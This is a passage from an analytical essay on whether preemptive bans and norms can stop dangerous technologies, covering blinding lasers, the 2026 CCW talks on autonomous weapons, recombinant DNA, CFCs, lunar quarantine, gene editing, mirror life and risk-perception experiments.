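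None of this would have been enough while governments still thought the weapon was fictional. Early in 1995, two kinds of laser that could be used to blind people went on sale. One was a "laser disturber" that China North Industries advertised as a way to injure or dizzy the eyes of enemy soldiers. The advertisements got the attention of ministries that had been indifferent to twenty years of Swedish proposals. The ICRC also warned that the weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

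The campaign succeeded during a very short period when the weapon was real enough to worry people but not yet hard to give up. It is an unusual case in which Collingridge's dilemma was avoided. The Pentagon cancelled the US Army's hand-held laser programme, which would have cost about $250 million, little more than a month after the Army awarded the first production contract. If the conference had met five years earlier, many governments would probably not have taken the danger seriously. If it had met five years later, several armies might have had the lasers in service and trained soldiers to use them.

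### Were the weapons simply not worth keeping?

Another explanation is that governments ban only weapons they don't need. M. W. Royse, who wrote about aerial bombardment in 1928, thought that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it. Price likewise attributes the 1899 gas declaration partly to the belief that gas wasn't essential.

The laser ban seems to fit this explanation. SIPRI says blinding lasers have limited military value. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Crootof points out that armies could often achieve the same purpose with "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily, and could keep using lasers to aim other weapons. They could even use lasers to kill, which she calls a morally bizarre result.

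But there is reason to doubt Lodal's remark. By 1992 the US Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had drawn up requirements for small laser systems, according to Arkin, and Human Rights Watch found a later "validated requirement" from the Marines. Some of these may have been for lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors rather than cause blindness. Even so, parts of the armed forces evidently thought lasers against people or their equipment were worth having. After months of public criticism, the Pentagon decided that it had no need to blind anyone. The judgment that the weapon had little military value was therefore partly a result of the moral argument, and can't fully explain why that argument succeeded.

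Governments can misjudge a weapon's military value as well as its harm. In 1899 they thought they could do without gas, but in 1915 they changed their minds. Governments may agree to ban a weapon because it seems useless, but the ban will be harder to maintain if the weapon turns out to be useful.

A high military value can even help a ban, because governments care about what their rivals might do with the weapon. Let *a* be what a government expects to gain from having the weapon itself, and *b* what it expects to lose if its rivals have it. A ban that everyone obeys costs the government *a* and saves it *b*, so it should support the ban if

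b > a

however large both are. In 1907 Britain thought aircraft would do more for its rivals than for itself, and France, Germany and Italy thought the opposite. Much the same calculation may explain Russia's offer in 1868 and the enthusiasm of Britain's rivals for banning the dum-dum. The ICRC's experts made a version of the argument about lasers in 1991. They estimated that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would face the same weapon.

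This assumes that the rivals comply. If there is only a probability *p* that they will, and the government itself always does, the condition becomes

p × b > a

and a ban on a weapon that is easy to hide looks much less attractive. (The formula leaves out a good deal, including public opinion and the chance that a government will cheat too.)

Military value therefore explains part of the record. It explains the end of the balloon ban and the use of gas well, but it is a weaker explanation for explosive bullets, which armies have mostly avoided despite their recognised use. Four cases are too few to put much weight on any general law.

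### Can a failed ban still do some good?

Defenders of early rules reply that a ban has not necessarily failed when armies first break it. New law builds on old law, they argue, so an early rule deserves credit for any restraint at the time and for later rules that grew from it. Even a cynical or badly drafted ban can create an expectation that using a weapon needs justification, and governments rarely remove that expectation altogether.

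The dum-dum bullet is good evidence for this view. When the Hague conference debated it, the president of the responsible commission pointed out that the proposed wording was close to what Britain had already approved in St Petersburg. Price similarly argues that the norm against gas survived the First World War because the 1899 declaration had already brought gas under legal control. But by the time governments agreed in Geneva in 1925 to ban the use of gas in war, they had also seen what it did, so the declaration can't be the only reason for the ban.

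The bombing of cities was harder to ban. After the balloon ban lapsed, governments kept trying to write rules for air war. In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but the major powers never adopted them. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. The proposal failed, partly because some delegates thought a country could turn its civil airliners into bombers.

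These efforts had some lasting effect. France justified its first large air raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that the factories produced poison gas. Governments don't usually make excuses for conduct that they expect everyone to accept, so in Bicchieri's terms, the normative expectation seems to have survived even as the empirical expectation, that others would hold back, was disappearing. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China in the 1930s, and at the start of the Second World War governments promised not to target civilians from the air. The historian Tami Davis Biddle describes the rules as a "moral trellis" that the combatants could not wholly ignore or wholly tear down.

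Governments did ignore most of the early rules on air warfare. Air raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. The balloon ban dates from 1899, but governments didn't agree on a full set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977. The early rules supplied some of the language, and a Tokyo court relied on the 1923 rules in 1963 when it considered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the destruction of so many cities is a simpler explanation for the 1977 agreement than the influence of a few unratified texts.

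It is also hard to see what evidence would count against the argument. Almost every law follows some earlier attempt, so finding one doesn't show that it helped. Governments had not banned anti-personnel landmines before armies used them, yet many countries agreed to a ban in 1997, after mines had injured civilians for decades. A failed early ban may make a later rule easier to write, but it evidently isn't necessary. And if an early ban helps mainly after a disastrous war, it offers little reassurance about a technology whose first disaster might be too severe to recover from.

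### Are autonomous weapons like blinding lasers?

Campaigners now want to repeat the success of Protocol IV with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch argues that the laser ban shows how to do it. It notes that governments banned blinding lasers despite doubts about whether existing law already covered them, and that the ban didn't stop the development of other lasers. It thinks a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise allow self-driving cars and remote-controlled drones.

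The memorandum also draws a parallel between how autonomous weapons and lasers would spread. In July 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons would be cheap, need no rare materials and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". A government that expects to face such weapons has a selfish reason to ban them, as the ICRC's experts had argued about lasers.

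Crootof agrees that autonomous weapons need regulation but rejects the precedent. She combined her own historical study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts, and arrived at twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one of them, an active public campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Some of her contrasts are:

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons |
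|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Dazzlers could often do the same job | Few where people would die or react too slowly |
| Effects | Limited and well understood | New and hard to predict |
| Injuries | Worse than the military purpose required | Not necessarily worse, since they can carry ordinary weapons |
| Scope of a ban | Clear and narrow | No agreement on what counts as "fully" autonomous |
| Use by armed forces | None that states acknowledged | Some systems already in service |

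She adds that violations would be very hard to detect, because an observer can't easily see whether a person or a program chose the target. In the formula above, *p* would be low. She compares autonomous weapons to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban.

Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, and considers this a reason to act sooner. That is a good argument for the value of a ban, but Crootof objects that the same fact makes powerful states less willing to agree to one. She seems to be right, and later events have supported her. The United States regards the technology as indispensable to future wars and has consistently opposed a legal ban.

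The two sides disagreed about whether a ban would come before the weapons were used. In 2015, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons were already in use. The answer depends largely on how autonomous a weapon has to be to count. Ukraine has since fielded drones that may be able to attack without human oversight, so a treaty adopted now might be a response to small-scale harm, or it might just be late.

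### The negotiations in late 2026

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript published by the United Nations.

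The parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led a push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient.

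Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, describes the last days in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning it still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but by half past three it contained neither.

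The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. It goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

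The 1995 conference was able to agree on lasers despite its consensus rule because the United States had dropped its opposition beforehand. No such change has happened over autonomous weapons. Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Opponents of landmines did so after the 1995 conference deadlocked on mines, and they got their treaty within about two years, though the United States and Russia have never joined it.

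## Have scientists' predictions been enough to stop a technology?

Scientists published two well-known warnings in the summer of 1974. In June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. In July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments with genes. Neither group could point to anyone who had been harmed. Both warnings led to restrictions, but a worldwide treaty on the gases took another thirteen years, and by then a hole had appeared in the ozone layer.

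Three other civilian cases are the quarantine of astronauts returning from the Moon, the norm against editing genes that children will inherit, and the current effort to prevent "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. In these five cases the main worry was an accident or a side effect, whereas governments that banned weapons were mostly worried about what an enemy might do with them. The people who had to hold back were often the scientists who had noticed the danger.

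### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and phoned him to object that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a simple way to put foreign DNA into bacteria, and concern about such experiments extended to hundreds of laboratories.

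The 1974 letter asked for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't naturally have, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The concern had some factual basis, since biologists knew that *E. coli* colonises people and swaps genes with other bacteria, but nobody had tested whether the whole chain of events leading to harm could happen.

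As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded precautions. Experiments that looked more dangerous required more secure laboratories, and for the riskier ones researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

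NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, which a university could lose by breaking them. Private companies complied voluntarily. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Although the breach was technical, a Senate subcommittee later questioned members of the university about it.

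Microbiologists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. NIH scientists also exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. Decades of work since, much of it under light precautions, have caused no known outbreak.

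So the danger that worried Berg was probably small all along, and we can't credit the pause with averting a disaster. It is better evidence that scientists will accept a limit because of an untested danger, then loosen it when tests are reassuring. The guidelines have lasted almost fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural germs, and reduces bureaucracy for low-risk work.

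Critics have objected that scientists mainly kept control for themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with laboratory safety, on which they were the experts. Self-regulation also helped scientists avoid a law. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but Congress passed none of them.

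In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of local residents. After months of hearing from both sides, the board let the research go ahead under slightly stricter conditions than NIH's. Outsiders were evidently able to judge the question without panicking, which supports Kennedy's complaint. But it is hard to see who besides scientists could have raised the alarm in 1974, and those who did gave up experiments they wanted to do.

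### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They don't burn, they aren't very poisonous, and they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland realised that this last property was the problem. Because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock chlorine atoms off them. The chlorine (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

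Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the second reaction and can react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

Much of this chain was already well supported. Chemists had measured the important reactions in laboratories, James Lovelock had found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and doctors knew that pale-skinned people in sunny places got more skin cancer. Only the loss of ozone itself had never been observed, and its likely size was very uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Its estimates were falling just before the damage appeared.

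Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and pumps, roll-ons and other propellants were cheap substitutes. Many consumers had switched before the federal government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foam and electronics cleaning, and the government did not restrict those uses. World CFC production later began to rise again.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent each spring compared with earlier decades. None of the models had predicted it, because they left out reactions on the surface of icy cloud particles. The order of events matters for deciding how much governments agreed before the damage was seen:

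| Date | What governments agreed | What scientists knew about ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC spray cans, and a few other countries do much the same | A theory, with no observed loss |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, which promises cooperation but sets no limits | Still no published evidence of a hole |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol, which requires countries to halve CFC use by 1999 | A hole over Antarctica, with its cause in dispute |
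| June 1990 | A complete phase-out by 2000 in richer countries | Proof that CFCs cause the hole, and signs of loss over the northern hemisphere |

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the Montreal Protocol was a preventive treaty based on theory. His claim is plausible because negotiators set aside the Antarctic ozone hole, which nobody had explained, and the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks after they signed. But governments had argued for years without agreeing on any limit, and the hole probably had some influence on them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had also begun to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected the United States to restrict it anyway and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules.

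Prediction alone, then, got rid of most CFC spray cans in a few countries. When governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely, nobody had yet counted any skin cancers caused by the ozone hole. But the hole was a physical sign that the harm was on its way, and scientists could measure it and the public could see it on a satellite map. It motivated action much as victims did in the case of drink-driving.

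### Lunar quarantine

In the years before the Moon landings, the biologist Joshua Lederberg and others warned that a returning spacecraft might bring back microbes that nothing on Earth had any defence against. There was no evidence of life on the Moon, and most scientists expected to find none. The argument rested almost entirely on how much harm could follow if that expectation was wrong.

American public health and agriculture authorities took the risk of contamination from the Moon seriously enough to insist on precautions, and NASA built a special laboratory in Houston with sealed cabinets for the rocks and living quarters for the crew. The astronauts of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 stayed in isolation until about three weeks after they had been on the Moon. Governments had already agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial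 matter.

NASA followed the quarantine rules poorly. One early plan was to lift the capsule onto a ship with the crew sealed inside, but managers thought this too risky for the astronauts. Instead, a diver opened the hatch in the Pacific and threw in isolation suits, so anything floating in the cabin could have escaped into the air or the sea. In Houston, gloves tore and seals leaked, and about two dozen workers had to go into quarantine. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied the agency's records, concluded in 2023 that officials knew the system would probably fail to contain a dangerous microbe. NASA ended the quarantine in 1971, after finding no life in the samples and no illness in the animals it had exposed to them.

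This rule was easy to agree on because only a single agency with a huge budget had to follow it, and following it didn't prevent the mission. But whenever the quarantine conflicted with the crew's safety, NASA put the crew's safety first. Its managers had seen astronauts die in a launch-pad fire in 1967, while no one had ever observed a lunar germ.

### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier from 2012. Biologists predicted that it would sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells, and they had seen both happen in animals. In 2015 a Chinese team found the same faults in human embryos that could not have developed into babies. People also feared that such editing would lead to eugenics, which no experiment could confirm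 or rule out.

A broad professional norm formed quickly. In October 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee wanted a halt to heritable editing until the public had debated it (UN News, 2015). In December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it would be irresponsible to go ahead without better evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. Many European countries already prohibited it by law. China had had guidelines against it since 2003, but they carried no clear criminal penalty.

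In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. Fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, so the edit offered the girls very little benefit.

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment within about a day, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime from 2021. A survey of national policies published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited heritable editing, and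 none expressly permitted it.

In Bicchieri's terms, He's colleagues clearly held the normative expectation, and he knew it, since he worked in secret. But several scientists abroad knew of his plans or suspected them. Some told him privately that he was wrong, but none stopped him. They had no obvious authority to report him to, and some had promised confidentiality. He took encouragement from a 2017 report by the American national academies, which said that heritable editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. When a norm forbids something only for now, someone can decide that the time has come. By 2025 a few American companies were openly raising money to develop embryo editing.

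A norm is more likely to be broken when more people are able to break it. If 1,000 laboratories could do a forbidden experiment and each is independently 99.9 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is only 37 per cent. The norm against heritable editing could survive a violation because the experiment affected three children and governments had time to respond. If a forbidden technology can spread by itself, governments might not be able to contain the first violation.

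### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Evolution can't produce one from ordinary life, because it would have to flip all the molecules at once, so people would almost certainly have to build it. Nobody has done so, but it may become possible in the next 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

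Researchers wanted to make mirror bacteria partly because they might manufacture mirror-image drugs in bulk. Such drugs last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. Making a second kind of life also appealed to researchers for its own sake. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, quoted by Zimmer (2024) in *The New York Times*, called it "inherently incredibly cool". In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million towards building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists had warned as early as 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but the warning evidently didn't deter funders.

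A stronger warning came in December 2024, when 38 scientists, Adamala among them, published their analysis in *Science*. Some had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had begun by doubting that there was a serious risk. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, build their prediction from several steps:

1. Mirror bacteria could feed themselves. Many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and such nutrients are common in nature and inside animals.

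2. Immune systems might not respond properly. They recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and in experiments mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares them for immune cells and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

3. Infection would need no special tricks. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to, they could multiply.

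4. Little in the wild would keep their numbers down. The viruses that prey on bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work.

If this is right, mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they don't claim it would happen. They also don't trust containment. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily.

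Dr Perrin, an immunologist, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that the analysis covered too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a germ virulent, and the large stock of existing drugs. Later work on the drugs mostly supports the warning. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, and WHO expects only a handful to be useful, according to its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The evidence about immunity is less certain. Ireland notes that the sugars immune systems use to tell their own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness across species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre, thinks that a laboratory could test immune detection without building anything dangerous, much as NIH's mouse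 experiments tested one of the fears about recombinant DNA. However, testing the whole chain would require a living mirror bacterium, which the warning is meant to stop anyone from creating.

Adamala and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life, as American law has done with new medicines since 1938. Unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, they want nobody to create it or fund attempts to do so. They would also block two late steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins, but would not add restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules.

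Scientists have largely gone along with warnings against creating mirror life. In February 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at another Asilomar conference signed an appeal against creating it unless future research shows that it would be safe. The Think Global Health article reporting the appeal adds that, to its authors' knowledge, all research aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, noting that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both claims could be true if those laboratories have since given up that goal, but nobody has a way to check.

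More meetings followed, including one at the Institut Pasteur that June (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025). Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, announced in November 2025 that it would not fund work towards mirror organisms, and several others have taken similar positions. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a group that is drafting policy proposals, with co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China. None of these bodies can stop a laboratory that funds its own work.

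The United States Government (2026) issued a policy on 20 July that contains the first government rule with real penalties. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rule can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Like the guidelines of 1976, the policy is enforced through funding. Universities that take federal funds must report privately funded work of this kind, but institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and the policy says that stopping privately funded research will take a further law. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban made sense yet, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*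 (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where research should stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make it much easier to produce mirror proteins, including useful drugs. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. According to WHO, some scientists regard mirror ribosomes as a red line, while Fady says he could accept them if nobody ever put one into a cell. The pressure to cross this line will grow. In March 2026, BBC Science Focus reports, the UN's scientific advisory board said laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

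Kalra and colleagues argue that rules have to come before the first mirror organism, because the first successful experiment may also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They expect few reliable warning signs, so waiting and adapting would offer little protection. They also say some people might go ahead anyway because they reject the scientific concerns, think they can control the risk, or imagine a controllable weapon. Unlike with most weapons, a government that believes the prediction has nothing to gain from owning the organism, whatever its rivals do, so it has little reason to cheat on a ban, but a government that doesn't believe it might see an advantage. Restraint therefore depends heavily on everyone accepting the same science, which is why Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin with shared risk assessments and open collaboration with China.

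### Why did some predictions work better than others?

| Case | Who had to hold back | Cost of restraint | Substitutes | Quality of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps hundreds of laboratories | Months of delay, then safer facilities | Weakened bacteria | Plausible, but overestimated the danger |
| CFCs | A small number of producers, but users in every country | Low for spray cans, higher elsewhere | Cheap for spray cans, slow to arrive for other uses | Strong on the chemistry, weak on the amount of damage |
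| Lunar quarantine | Mainly NASA | A small part of the Apollo budget | Not needed, since the missions went ahead | No evidence of any organism |
| Heritable gene editing | Thousands of laboratories and clinics | Low for most families | Embryo screening in most cases | Good on editing errors, poor on long-term effects |
| Mirror life | Very few laboratories now, many more later | Low so far | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules | Detailed, but partly untested |

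The predictions with the strongest theory behind them did not lead to the most restraint. Governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty on CFCs, although the chemistry was among the strongest of the five cases. NASA built a laboratory specifically to guard against lunar microbes, the weakest case of the five.

Cheap substitutes seem to matter more than the quality of the science, and CFCs provide the clearest evidence. In 1978 the American government banned CFCs in spray cans but still allowed them in refrigerators. The same theory predicted the same damage from both uses, so the quality of the science can't explain the difference.

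The number of people able to break a rule seems to affect whether it is kept more than whether it is adopted. Biologists quickly agreed on a rule against heritable genome editing, although thousands of them could have done it, and one later did. Few laboratories are capable of mirror-life work today, but more will be as the methods get easier, so the lack of violations so far may be due more to the difficulty of the work than to the strength of the norm.

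Five cases can't settle much, and they are a biased sample, because people remember the predictions that led to a conference or a treaty. Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded petrol belongs in the same table. His theory was good and he turned out to be right, but companies were already selling the additive at a profit and had no wish to replace it. Mirror life has much less going for it commercially or strategically. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts it with nuclear technology, which offered states a strategic advantage and, some once believed, a cheap way to dig canals and harbours, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer very little. If scientists prevent mirror life, they will have shown that a prediction can stop a technology hardly anyone needs, but not that it can stop a profitable product already on sale.

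## Can people feel bound by a norm against a harm nobody has seen?

A treaty or a guideline changes little unless people are willing to hold one another to it. Several scientists abroad knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing, but none stopped him. The effect of France's 1978 drink-driving law wore off within months, although most of the public approved of the law. If nobody has seen the harm, people have to take the danger seriously on someone else's word, give something up to avoid it, and object when others don't.

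### Warnings and experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about the same gambles. Each of 100 students at the Technion in Israel was given three problems from a set of six. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see the outcomes, before choosing one to play for real money at two cents a point.

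The gamble is slightly the worse option, since it loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took it, compared with 72 per cent of those who had clicked the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In all six, students who read about a rare event chose as if it were more likely than it was, while students who learned by clicking chose as if it were less likely.

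The students who clicked made a median of only 15 clicks across both buttons, and someone who tries a button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never meeting a loss that comes up one time in ten. Of the 25 students who sampled this problem, 12 met the loss less often than its true odds would predict. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. So part of the effect comes from small samples, which those 12 students may have judged sensibly. But students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half. Someone with long experience can therefore still underweight a rare loss if it hasn't happened lately.

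Later experiments found the same gap, though it was usually smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the studies that let people sample the options before choosing. The average gap was about 19 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 when both were risky.

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, apply this to vaccination. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes a fever seizure in at least 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one case, so most doctors' experience is reassuring. A parent who reads about the seizures, however, may give them too much weight. Doctors are right to be calm about the vaccine, because the diseases are more dangerous. But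 engineers who work with a new technology every day would feel equally calm about a rare catastrophe, whether or not they were right.

Hertwig and Wulff report that people give a warning more weight when it comes at the start than when it follows a run of safe experience, and that an early warning can make caution the default for later choices. Collingridge argued for acting early because technologies become harder to change. The effect of early warnings is a second reason to act early, and it would hold even if technologies stayed easy to change.

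More information doesn't always make people more careful. The psychologist Ben Newell, writing for UNSW (2015), describes a game in which players, mostly students, chose 400 times which of three villages to live in. One was perfectly safe but earned them few points. The other two earned them more but had occasional disasters, and the players knew the risks from the start. One group heard only about disasters that hit their own house, a second about any that hit their village, and a third about every disaster in both risky villages. The third group took the most risks. Newell thinks this is because the full reports mostly showed them that nothing was happening. He is wary of generalising from an invented world, but something similar may be happening around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone of greatest danger and have stayed despite volcanologists'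 warnings and offers of cash to move.

These results seem to favour warning people about a technology before they start using it. But "description" in these experiments means exact odds, and nobody can give exact odds for a harm without precedent. Hertwig and Wulff treat this as a separate case, in which people have neither experience nor a proper description, and they say research on the gap between description and experience cannot help there. Someone who hears that a new organism might kill millions, with a probability that nobody knows, could exaggerate the danger or dismiss it.

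### Paying to avoid a shared loss

People can take a danger seriously and still fail to prevent it if everyone would rather leave prevention to others. Manfred Milinski and colleagues turned this problem into a game in 2008. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

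A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. So paying was clearly worthwhile for the group only at 90 per cent. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game. The players couldn't talk to one another, which probably explains some of the failures.

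In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew about the danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. A group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so it needed at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

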